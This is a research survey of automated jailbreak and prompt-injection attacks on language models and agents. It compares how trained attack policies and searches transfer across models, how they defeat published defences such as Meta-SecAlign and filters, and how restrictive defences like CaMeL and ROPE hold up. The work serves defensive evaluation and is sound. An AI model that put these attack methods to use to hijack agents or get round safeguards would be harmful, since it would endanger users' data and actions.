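Angell and colleagues tried to predict which prompts would transfer. They sent 10,329 jailbreak prompts (33 techniques applied to 313 harmful requests) to 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and sampled ten answers to each from every model. A judge scored each answer from 0 for safe or irrelevant to 1 for harmful and helpful. A prompt's strength on a model was the average of its ten scores, and the prompt counted as a success if at least one answer scored 0.5 or higher. To measure how similar two models were, they gave both models 10,000 ordinary prompts and checked whether prompts that lay close together in one model's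 internal representations also lay close together in the other's.

The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Prediction was never weak between very similar models, though it was also strong between some dissimilar ones. The relationship between similarity and prediction was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

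Their measure of prediction is the chance that a prompt that succeeds on the second model was stronger on the first model than a prompt that fails on the second. It shows whether the ranking of prompts carries over, but not how many prompts succeed, so it could be perfect even if only 1% of prompts succeeded on the second model.

An experiment gives better evidence that similarity causes transfer. Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, and mixed in some of the imitator's own refusals to preserve its safety training. The two models became more similar internally, and jailbreaks built on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. The training may also have changed other things, such as how readily the imitator refuses, so similarity may not account for the whole improvement.

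### Slingshot on eleven other models

Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, trained a policy called Slingshot to talk an AI agent into misusing its tools. Slingshot has no tools and can only converse with the agent, so the attack is closer to a jailbreak than to a prompt injection, though a program checks whether it succeeded. The researchers trained Slingshot from Qwen2.5-7B against an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B. They then ran it without further training against agents built on other models, with 100 attempts at each of 41 tasks.

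The middle column of the table gives the success rate of the same attacker before training, with whichever of two prompts worked better.

| Model behind the agent | Untrained attacker | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (training target) | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2% | 45.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 20.0% | 39.2% |
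| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.1% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.4% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama 70B | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Training raised the attacker's success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash by only 15 percentage points, from 40.7%. The researchers had chosen the 41 tasks because the untrained attacker nearly always failed at them against Qwen2.5-32B, but this didn't ensure that the tasks would be hard against Gemini. The gain of about 32 points against DeepSeek V3.1 is better evidence that Slingshot had learned something useful beyond its training target.

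Slingshot did worse than the untrained attacker against the last three models in the table. GPT-5 Nano refused 99% of Slingshot's attempts, compared with 62% for the untrained attacker with an adversarial prompt. Slingshot's training had converged on short, command-like requests, and this style evidently triggered refusals in some models that had complied with a few of the untrained attacker's requests.

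The test is weaker evidence of transfer to new requests. Nellessen and Kachman wrote a few scenarios by hand and expanded them into 575 tasks by changing names, details and phrasing. They drew both the training and test tasks from this pool, so a test task might differ from a training task only in the kind of document the attacker wants.

### The staged attacker on seven other models

Yin and colleagues trained their attacker against GPT-5.6-Terra in its last stage of training, then tested it on more recent models. The table gives its ASR@10 on AgentDyn. The attacker had trained on the GitHub tasks, so only the daily-life and shopping columns combine new tasks with a new target.

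| Target | GitHub | Daily life | Shopping | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra (training target) | 58.3% | 45.0% | 31.7% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 94.4% | 97.0% | 94.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with the SecOPD defence | 80.0% | 97.5% | 82.8% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 80.0% | 47.0% | 15.0% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 46.7% | 35.5% | 25.0% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 43.9% | 20.5% | 2.8% | 22.3% |
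| Gemini-3.6-flash | 25.6% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 16.7% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 7.3% |

The researchers also ran the untrained attacker and AgentDyn's standard hand-written injection on all six new targets other than Sol. The untrained attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time on Muse-Spark-1.2 and never on the other five. The hand-written injection succeeded 3.6% of the time against the SecOPD model and never against the rest. Nearly all of the success in this table therefore comes from training, unlike Slingshot's 56.0% on Gemini.

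The attacker succeeded less often on new tasks, which the overall figures don't show. On GPT-6-Luna, it succeeded in 80% of the familiar GitHub cases and 15% of the shopping cases. On GLM-5.3-flash, the rate fell from 43.9% to 2.8%. Some of this drop comes from the tasks themselves, since shopping was also the hardest domain on the training target, GPT-5.6-Terra. But the rate on that model fell only by about half, which suggests that changing the target and the tasks together can reduce success much more than changing the tasks alone.

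Success against an unfamiliar model also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. With a single attempt, the overall success rates were 71.4% on DeepSeek-v4-flash, 6.6% on Gemini-3.6-flash and 2.9% on GPT-5.6-Sol.

An attacker that transfers poorly to a new target can still reduce the training needed to attack it. When Yin and colleagues continued training their attacker against Muse-Spark-1.2, its ASR@10 rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. Without any training against Muse-Spark-1.3, a later version that Meta had described as more resistant to injections, the attacker then scored 73.9% on it, up from 22.0% before the extra training. In this case, most of what the attacker had learned still worked after the target was updated.

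*GenBreak* (2025) makes a similar claim for image generators. It describes a language model that learns to get past their safeguards, first from collected jailbreak prompts and then by reinforcement learning, and reports that the finished prompts transfer strongly between generators. This result covers only prompts the model has already written, so it doesn't show how well the model would handle new requests for a new generator.

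### New defences and new benchmarks

Two of the results above involve models specially trained against prompt injection, but neither isolates the effect of the defence. Meta-SecAlign-8B's defence works by keeping outside material in a separate input channel, and Nellessen and Kachman ran the model without that separation when they measured Slingshot's 39.2%. Slingshot's prompts also reach the agent as user messages, which the defence is not designed to make it ignore.

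The researchers point out that Slingshot succeeded more often against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a defended version of Llama 3.1 8B, than against the original model. They suggest that training a model against one kind of attack can weaken it against others. But even the untrained attacker, using a plain prompt, succeeded 20.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-8B and 0.4% against the original Llama. This is consistent with the researchers' suggestion, but it means that less of Slingshot's 39.2% success rate against Meta-SecAlign-8B is due to transfer.

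SecOPD is a more relevant test, since its developers designed it to resist adaptive injections. The staged attacker beat it in 87.1% of cases without having trained against it. Yin and colleagues did not run the same Qwen model without SecOPD, so the figure shows that the defended model is vulnerable but not how much protection the defence adds. A test of transfer to a new defence would compare the same model with and without that defence.

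Yin and colleagues tested transfer to a new benchmark by taking attackers trained only on AgentDyn's GitHub tasks and running them on AgentDojo. The attacker whose last training target was GPT-5.6-Luna reached an ASR@10 of 72.5% against Luna, compared with 87.5% on AgentDyn. The attacker that was then trained against GPT-5.6-Terra reached 29.9% against Terra, compared with 45.0% on AgentDyn. The untrained attacker and a hand-written injection scored zero on AgentDojo against both models.

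Results varied widely within AgentDojo. Against Terra, the attacker succeeded in 91.4% of the Slack cases and 17.7% of the office-workspace cases. Both attackers were tested on the same models they had trained against, so this test covers new tools and tasks but not new target models.

### Policies that carry over unevenly

A multi-turn attack policy can adapt to a new target by reading its replies. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained such policies with TRACE, a method that estimates how much each turn contributed to the final result and adjusts the reward accordingly. Their attacker, Qwen2.5-3B, had up to five turns to obtain an answer to a harmful request.

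A policy trained against GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 56.0% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B on HarmBench, with one conversation per request. A policy trained against Llama itself succeeded 79.7% of the time, and the untrained attacker 23.1%. Training against GPT-OSS-20B thus gave a little more than half the improvement that training against Llama did. He et al. found that single-target policies learn different habits depending on the target. Against Qwen2.5-7B, an attack could recover from a refusal in the first two turns. Against GPT-OSS-20B, an attack usually failed after an early refusal, so successful attacks had to start more cautiously.

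The researchers then trained one policy against GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B together. On Qwen2.5-7B, which it had not trained against, this policy averaged 89.6% success over three test sets, just below the 90.9% averaged by the policy trained on Qwen. The jointly trained policy also succeeded on 96.7% of requests with GPT-4o and 93.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those two tests allowed five conversations per request and used a different judge, so their results are not comparable with the 56.0%.

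RL-Hammer did much worse in a comparison that Chen and colleagues ran for their AutoInject paper. They trained RL-Hammer on 114 banking tasks with GPT-5-nano as the target and a budget of 3,900 queries. For AutoInject, they used five banking tasks where it had worked well, allowed up to 260 queries per task, and kept the finished strings. They were thus comparing a policy that writes a new injection for each case with fixed strings.

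The first test used one attacker goal with 16 banking tasks. The second used eight pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal, two from each part of AgentDojo. The table gives the average success rates.

| Target | One goal: AutoInject | One goal: RL-Hammer | Eight pairs: AutoInject | Eight pairs: RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (training target) | not reported | not reported | 10.0% | 25.0% |
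| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 22.9% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 4.2% | 20.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 2.1% | 15.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 0% | 55.8% | 0% |

RL-Hammer's score of zero on Gemini 2.5 Flash in the second test could be due to the unfamiliar tasks, the change of target model, or both. On GPT-5-nano, the model it was trained to attack, it succeeded on the two banking pairs and failed on the six from other domains, so unfamiliar tasks could explain most of its failures on Gemini. The first test separates the two causes better because all its tasks come from banking. RL-Hammer scored zero on Gemini there too, so the change of target did reduce its success, but AutoInject's strings did hardly any better.

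AutoInject's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 1.7% in the first test and 55.8% in the second, apparently because some attacker goals are much easier to achieve with that model than others. Two of the eight pairs in the second test, the banking pairs, have the same attacker goal as the first test. If AutoInject's strings succeeded on those two pairs only 1.7% of the time, they must have succeeded on the other six about 74% of the time to reach an average of 55.8%.

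The strings may not account for all of that. AutoInject adds its string to a hand-written injection, which the paper describes in two ways, so it could be either of two candidates. On the full AgentDojo benchmark with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one candidate alone succeeds 0.5% of the time and the other 23.6%. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the hand-written injection alone succeeds on the eight pairs, so the learned string's contribution is unknown.

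The samples are also small. RL-Hammer's zero success rate on the eight pairs comes from three training runs with one prompt per pair, or 24 prompts. If those were independent, the result would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 12% at the 95% confidence level. AutoInject's averages come from 15 runs, using strings that researchers picked because they had succeeded in training. AutoInject scored high against Gemini, but the agent completed the user's own task only 6.7% of the time, compared with 50% without an attack, so a user would probably notice that something had gone wrong.

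### Carrying over written strategies

PIMiner, the system that stores its strategies as text, should transfer more easily to new targets. Wang and colleagues argue that policies trained by reinforcement learning often transfer poorly. They built PIMiner's library from attacks on four models (GPT-5-nano, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and tested it on nine, using 21 cases from IPIArena, a benchmark that includes browser and coding agents, and 30 from AgentDojo.

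With up to ten attempts per case, PIMiner succeeded in 76.2% of IPIArena cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61.9% against GPT-5.1, neither of which it had attacked before. It succeeded in only 42.9% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of its training targets. Against Claude Opus 4.5, it succeeded in 1 of 21 IPIArena cases and 1 of 30 AgentDojo cases. The target's strength evidently mattered more than whether PIMiner had attacked it before.

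PIMiner's attacker, Claude Opus 4.7, can learn about the new target during these tests because it sees the result of each attempt before the next and keeps notes from earlier cases in the same test. The tests therefore do not measure transfer alone. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues ran PAIR with and without the library against GPT-4o-mini on IPIArena, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker model. PAIR succeeded in 14% of cases without the library and 52% with the three most relevant strategies in its instructions. The sample is small (3 successes compared with 11), but GPT-4o-mini was not a training target and Gemini had not helped to build the library, so the strategies remained useful with both a different attacker and a different target.

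### Why some attacks transfer

One explanation is that models share weaknesses because their developers use similar data and methods. The imitation experiment by Angell and colleagues supports this for fixed prompts. The staged attacker's results support it for policies, since prompts learned on GPT-5.6-Terra worked against several other companies' models where the untrained attacker failed. But models from the same developer don't always share weaknesses. Slingshot, which trained on Qwen2.5-32B, did far better against DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash than against the 14- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Nellessen and Kachman suggest that vulnerabilities depend on a model's safety training rather than its architecture. If so, safety training would have to differ considerably within the Qwen2.5 family, but Nellessen and Kachman did not test whether it does.

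A strong training target may also help, because crude attacks earn no reward against it. Yin and colleagues compared what their attackers wrote at different stages and found that the attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini openly contradicted the user's instructions, while later attackers learned to avoid the conflict. Training against GPT-5.6-Terra failed without an earlier stage against GPT-5.6-Luna, a stronger target than GPT-4o-mini. But that stage also added more training and a second target, so strength alone may not explain its benefit. Yin and colleagues tried only the final attacker on the new targets in the table above, so the results don't show whether an attacker from an earlier stage would have transferred as well.

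The results for TRACE show that training against a more resistant target is not enough to make an attack transfer well. GPT-OSS-20B withstood PAIR and several other methods much better than Llama 3.1 8B did, yet the policy trained on GPT-OSS-20B lost much of its success when used against Llama. A policy can learn to exploit peculiarities of a harder target that other models do not share.

Training on varied targets should make such specialised habits less rewarding. He and colleagues' mixed policy fits this explanation, and Wang and colleagues attribute GPT-Red's generalisation to the range of models it trained against. Variety has a drawback when some targets are much easier to attack than others, because a policy can earn most of its reward from the easy ones. He and colleagues chose their two targets for their stronger safety behaviour, so their experiment doesn't separate the effect of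 variety from that of target strength. They could separate the two by comparing a policy trained on two strong targets with policies trained for just as long on each target alone, then repeating the comparison with two weak targets.

Some attacks appear to transfer simply because the new target is weak. Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out many of Slingshot's tasks for an untrained attacker. In the test with eight pairs, AutoInject's strings, built on GPT-5-nano, worked more often on four other models than on GPT-5-nano. DeepSeek-v4-flash is a less clear case because it is weak against a particular kind of learned attack but resistant to cruder ones. The staged attacker beat it more easily than the model it was trained against, which suggests that DeepSeek-v4-flash is weaker, but the untrained attacker and the hand-written injection never succeeded on it.

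The best-supported explanation is that attacks carry over partly because some targets are weak, which the untrained attackers test directly. Shared weaknesses most likely explain the rest, because policies such as the staged attacker succeed against a new target without receiving any information about it. Strength and variety in training probably affect which weaknesses a policy learns to use, but the published experiments change both at once, so their effects can't be separated.

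### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A test of transfer to a new model should change only the model. The simplest design tests the attacker on requests from training and on new ones, first against the training target and then against the new target. In the comparison of RL-Hammer with AutoInject, this design would have shown how much of RL-Hammer's trouble came from the new tasks and how much from Gemini. Tests of transfer to a new defence or benchmark should likewise change only the defence or the benchmark.

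To compare a policy with a search, the experimenter should also test both on the same cases, with the same number of queries to the new target, the same feedback, and the same judge or program to decide success. The attacker models should be the same size, and the comparison should count the resources used for training on the old target. If only the search may learn from the new target, the result measures the value of that feedback as well as the value of training.

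Besides the untrained attacker and the best fixed prompt from training, the controls should include a policy trained directly on the new target, to show how much effectiveness is lost in transfer. For attacks that add learned text to a hand-written injection, the hand-written part also needs to be tested alone.

An experimenter needs nearly 400 independent cases per attack to distinguish a true success rate of 50% from one of 40%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running both attacks on the same cases can reduce that number. The experimenter also needs multiple training runs, however many cases there are, because separate runs can settle on different patterns of attack, as RL-Hammer's did, and one pattern may transfer to a given model where another fails.

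## What an attack result shows about a safety mechanism

Researchers usually take a successful attack as evidence that a safety mechanism has a weakness, and a run of failed attacks as evidence that it works. The first inference depends mostly on facts about the test, which an experimenter can check, but the second also depends on the attacker's skill.

### From a success to a weakness

The inference from a successful attack has three premises:

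1. The attacker had a certain level of access and a certain budget, and the safety mechanism was running as its developers intended.
2. The attacker found a prompt that made the target model do a particular thing.
3. The developers meant the mechanism to stop the model from doing that thing.

If all three premises are true, a single success shows that the mechanism has at least one weakness that an attacker with this access and budget can find. But any of them can be false. The first was false in Slingshot's test on Meta-SecAlign-8B, which left out the separate channel for outside material, so the defence wasn't running as intended. The second was false for the 274 attacks that the Commonwealth Bank's judge wrongly recorded as successes. The third is false if a nudity detector counts a picture of bare feet as nudity.

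One successful attack doesn't show how often the mechanism fails or whether an attacker with less access could find the same weakness. For example, an attack guided by an image generator's loss can show that an erased concept is still in the generator, but a user of a finished image service couldn't run the same search. The mechanism may still be useful, because it may stop most attackers.

### From a failure to safety

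The inference from failed attacks has two premises:

1. An attacker with a certain level of access and a certain budget tried to get past the mechanism and never succeeded.
2. If the mechanism had a weakness, this attacker would have found it.

A failed attack shows only that this attacker didn't find a weakness. To conclude that the mechanism has none, we would also need to know that the attacker would have found any weakness that existed, and the test doesn't establish that. For example, ReLAPSe's shared policy never recovered nudity from the generator altered by EraseDiff, but the same method succeeded in 19% of cases when Kolton and colleagues trained it on one picture at a time.

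A failed test still counts for something, and Bayes' theorem shows how much. Let w be the probability, before the test, that the mechanism has a weakness, and d the probability that the attacker would find it if it existed. After a failed test, the probability of a weakness is

w(1 − d) / (1 − wd).

Suppose that w, the probability that a new defence has a weakness, is 0.9, which is reasonable given how many earlier defences have failed. If an attack fails, that probability barely falls, to 0.89, when the attack had a 10% chance of finding the weakness (d = 0.1), but it falls to 0.47 when the attack had a 90% chance. Running one fixed injection on more tasks measures that injection's success rate more precisely, but it hardly raises d, because only a different kind of prompt may exploit the weakness.

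One way to estimate d is to run the same attacker against the target without the defence. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind TRACE) did this for several defences against prompt injection, using an evolutionary search led by a language model with 4 billion parameters. The search succeeded on only 7 of 40 tasks against undefended Llama 3.1 8B, so its 5 successes on the same tasks against a version with the Meta-SecAlign defence are weak evidence that the defence works. Against an undefended GPT-OSS-20B, the search succeeded on 37 of 40, so its failures against a hardened version of that model are much more informative.

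### One defence and five attackers

To make Meta-SecAlign-70B resist prompt injection, its developers trained it on pairs of responses to prefer the one that answered the user over the one that obeyed an injection. Chen and colleagues tested it on the 32 AgentDojo cases they considered hardest, which combined two user tasks with four attacker goals in each of the benchmark's four environments.

Five of AgentDojo's six hand-written templates never succeeded, and the sixth succeeded on one case (3.12%). AutoInject, which trained a new attacker on each case with up to 260 queries, succeeded on seven (21.88%). A researcher who had tried only the templates would have concluded that the model was almost immune.

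With so few cases, AutoInject's true success rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 39%. The zeros are uncertain too, since a template with no successes in 32 cases could still have a true success rate of up to about 9%. Neither range applies to a different attacker.

It is less clear why AutoInject did better. It adds its learned text to a hand-written template, and both of the templates it may have used scored 0% on their own, so the template alone doesn't explain the result. But AutoInject also had far more attempts at each case, and repeating a template 260 times would show how much the extra attempts contributed. The reason for AutoInject's advantage matters for comparing attack methods, but its seven successes reveal a weakness in Meta-SecAlign-70B either way.

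AutoInject's failures on the other 25 cases are also weak evidence of safety. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked Meta-SecAlign with an evolutionary search and succeeded 96% of the time on AgentDojo. According to Chen and colleagues, that search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite prompts, allowed up to 800 queries and had access to the agent's full output. AutoInject's policy is far smaller than Gemini 2.5 Pro and doesn't receive that output.

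| Attacker | Test | Success rate against Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed injections | AgentDojo, original evaluation of the defence | 2% |
| Six hand-written templates | 70B model, 32 hard cases | 0% to 3% |
| Evolutionary search with a 4B attacker model | 8B model, 40 cases | 12.5% |
| AutoInject | 70B model, 32 hard cases | 21.9% |
| Evolutionary search of Nasr and colleagues | AgentDojo | 96% |

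The tests used different cases and sometimes different model sizes, so the table can't rank the attackers exactly. But scores for one kind of defence ranged from 0% to 96%, so a low score means little without a description of the attacker.

### Attacking published defences again

Meta-SecAlign was one of 12 published defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked again. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, based on fixed sets of attacks or on general search methods with small budgets. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used a lot of computation. They also checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out scoring errors.

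The table shows 11 of the 12 defences.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | 100% |
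| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for repeated actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

The twelfth, Data Sentinel, uses a secret word to check whether a text has changed what a model is doing. The attackers got past it every time and made the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as an undefended model.

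The researchers used reinforcement learning against RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel, and search against the other defences. In the reinforcement learning attack, a model proposed a prompt, saw the target's response and a score, and revised the prompt for up to five rounds. It went through 32 sessions for each case, and GRPO updated its weights across sessions. Since each defence faced only the kind of attack that the researchers thought most likely to work, the results can't show whether training or search is better. They also give little indication of how much computation either attack needs, because the researchers deliberately set no tight limit on it.

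More than 500 people also took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they defeated every defended agent they were given. On a subset of these challenges, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. Testing with only the search, even though it is a strong automated attack, would have made almost a third of the challenges look safe.

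Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove that a defence is robust. At best, it can show that a serious attempt to break the defence failed. Their results are also a reason to set w high for a new defence of these kinds, as in the calculation above. In Ma and colleagues' tests with AutoDojo, PIGuard likewise stopped every standard injection but not the adapted ones.

### Defences that restrict what an agent can do

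All 12 defences depend on a model or filter responding correctly to text that an attacker may have written. Other defences limit what the agent can do after reading such text. The argument for these is based on how they work, so it doesn't depend on the assumption that some attacker would have found any weakness in them.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads emails and web pages but can't call tools. An injected instruction can therefore mislead the second model about an email's contents, but it can't add an action to the plan. The system also records where each value came from, so it can stop private data from going to the wrong place.

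*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose its actions as it goes but checks the values it uses. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a document Lily has shared and email her the summary. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the request and decides which sources may supply the recipient's address, perhaps the request itself and emails the platform has verified as coming from Lily. When the agent tries to send the email, an ordinary program checks whether the address appears in one of those sources. If the document contains an instruction to send the summary to somebody else, the agent may obey it, but ROPE blocks the email because that address appears only in the document.

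The program's decision depends only on the proposed value, the rule and the trusted sources. The attacker can't write to the trusted sources or influence the rule, so no rewording of the injection can change the decision about a given address, including any wording that a learned attack policy might find. Ma and colleagues prove this formally.

The proof holds only if the platform identifies the source of each text correctly, the user's trusted records contain no values planted by an attacker, and the list of tools and values that can cause harm is complete. Even then, the guarantee covers only some attacks. An injection could persuade the agent to choose the wrong address from several that ROPE accepts, influence the wording of an email, which ROPE often doesn't restrict, or make the agent tell the user something false. Attack tests are still useful for a defence like this, but they should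 look for tools missing from the list and wrongly labelled sources as well as for more persuasive wording.

On AgentDyn, 0.2% to 0.3% of attacks against ROPE succeeded, depending on the model behind the agent, and AutoDojo's adapted injections barely changed that rate. DRIFT also restricts the agent's actions, but it uses a language model to decide whether the agent may depart from its plan. With Qwen3-235B, AutoDojo raised the success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5%. A restriction that depends on a model's judgment of untrusted text has the same problem as a filter.

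### What the restrictions cost

These defences make agents finish fewer tasks. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, an undefended agent completed 46.7% of AgentDyn's tasks and one with ROPE completed 36.7%. The figure was 18.3% with DRIFT and lower still with two other restrictive defences, PFI (15.0%) and Progent (6.7%). An agent with CaMeL completed none, because CaMeL prevents the changes of plan that every AgentDyn task requires.

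CaMeL reduces task completion much less when the agent can plan in advance. On AgentDojo, He and colleagues found that with no attack, Qwen3-4B completed 57.7% of tasks with CaMeL and 61.9% without it. Under five kinds of fixed attack, it completed 37.1% with CaMeL and 44.5% without, and CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 33.3% to 1.7%. A bank might accept these restrictions for an agent that pays invoices from a fixed list, but they would be useless for an assistant that has to follow instructions in a colleague's email.

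ROPE also blocks some legitimate actions. If an agent correctly works out a value that doesn't appear word for word in an accepted source, the check can reject it. Compared with the other defences, ROPE did best on tasks where the user names the action but the agent has to look up a detail such as an address. Averaged over four models, agents completed 44.2% of these tasks with ROPE and 24.2% with DRIFT.

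Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AutoInject doesn't apply to defences that fix the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. They argue that such defences remove the flexibility that makes agents useful. The results for ROPE suggest that the loss of usefulness can be moderate, though losing a fifth of the tasks that GPT-4o-mini could otherwise have completed is still substantial.

### Why a count of successes overstates coverage

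Developers who can't restrict an agent in this way often train it to resist attacks that a red team has found. They then need to know how many different weaknesses those attacks exploit. An attack policy rewarded only for success tends to produce similar prompts, so thousands of successful prompts may all exploit the same weakness.

One standard measure of variety is the effective number of strategies, 1/Σp_k², where p_k is the share of successes that use strategy k. Suppose a policy produces 7,000 successful prompts, of which 95% use one strategy and 1% use each of five others. Its effective number is 1/(0.95² + 5 × 0.01²), or about 1.1. A collection of 600 successful prompts spread evenly over the same six strategies has an effective number of 6.

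He and colleagues tested whether a larger collection of working injections makes a better training set. They ran PISmith and RL-Hammer against Qwen3-4B on AgentDyn's 560 cases. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the cases and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. They tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo cases with three attacks not used in training.

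The strongest of the three attacks hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of cases and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reported this in November as a case of more attacks leaving agents easier to hijack. These figures compare the two trained copies with each other, so they don't show that training on PISmith's attacks made the model weaker than it was before training.

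PISmith's collection also gave the weaker agent in two of three further comparisons, which used Llama 3.1 8B or a simpler form of training.

| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 hijacked | 19 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation of correct actions | 6 | 8 |
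| Qwen3-4B, imitation of correct actions | 6 | 5 |

Three of these differences are only one or two cases, and even the largest could be due to chance. The results are good evidence that a bigger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that it makes the defence worse. Zorz points out that the researchers chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks.

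### Rewarding new kinds of attack

He et al. suspected that PISmith and RL-Hammer kept repeating a few strategies. To check, they had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, then reduced these descriptions to a small set of recurring strategies. Another model rated, from 0 to 1, how well these strategies explained attacks from a separate source. Both tools kept finding successful injections but few new strategies. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after about 50 of its 250 training steps.

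Their own system, PIPETTE, uses the same measure as a reward. Let s be 1 if an injection succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let E be the score for how well the known strategies explain it. The policy receives an additional reward of

s × (1 − E).

An injection earns almost no extra reward unless it both succeeds and uses a new strategy. PIPETTE regularly updates its list of known strategies and keeps the old ones, so the policy can't earn the extra reward again by returning to an earlier strategy.

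PIPETTE's score on the separate attacks reached about 0.60, and its collection produced the most resistant agent in all four comparisons. With reinforcement learning, the strongest attack hijacked Qwen3-4B in 20.0% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 10.0%. PIPETTE's collection for Qwen3-4B was also the largest of the three, with 8,299 injections, so a large collection is not a disadvantage in itself. Variety is a plausible but unproven explanation, because the collections also differ in other ways and a language model was used to classify strategies as new.

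Researchers had rewarded attackers for variety before RL-Hammer. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes how automated red-teamers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that didn't work. To avoid both problems, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to generate many different attacker goals and automatically created a reward for each. It also rewarded the attacker for using a style or tactic that differed from its earlier attempts, to avoid the kind of superficial variety that RL-Hammer later produced.

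An agent can also become harder to hijack by giving up whenever it sees something suspicious. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate correct actions under PISmith's attacks, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40.2% to 16.5%. PIPETTE therefore has a second part, which trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, with feedback on individual words as well as on the result. Agents trained this way completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, and the two searches hijacked them in at most 10% of the 40 cases.

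That 10% is open to the same doubt as the result of any other failed attack. The searches used a small attacker model and no knowledge of PIPETTE. The stronger search succeeded in only 30% of cases against SecOPD, whereas the staged attacker of Yin, Jin and colleagues succeeded 87.1% of the time against the same defence on another benchmark.

### Training the attacker and the defenders together

An attacker can also find new strategies because the old ones stop working. OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to find attacks on its browser agent in 2025, according to *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*. For *GPT-Red*, published in July 2026, OpenAI used self-play, training an attacker and a group of defending models at the same time.

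In each round, the attacker receives a goal, such as getting an agent to send out a private file, and one place where it can put text. It can test drafts before making its final attack. The attacker earns a reward if the final attack achieves the goal and stays within the rules, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes the user's task. Both then learn from their rewards. When the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another to keep earning rewards.

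OpenAI's smaller experiments support this design. Defenders became more robust, and improved faster, when the attacker was also learning than when its weights were fixed. Self-play with only one defender often led the attacker to settle on a narrow set of strategies. With nine defenders, the attacker learned to tailor its attacks to each one, and attacks written for one model often failed on others.

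OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84% of scenarios from a public prompt injection competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Part of this advantage comes from being able to test drafts. GPT-5.5, without special training, did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack, and much better when it could try attacks on the target first.

In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, people did better than an automated search, which seems to contradict this result. But those participants could watch the agent respond and try again, and a challenge counted as broken if any of them succeeded. The two studies also used different targets and attackers. OpenAI cautions that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

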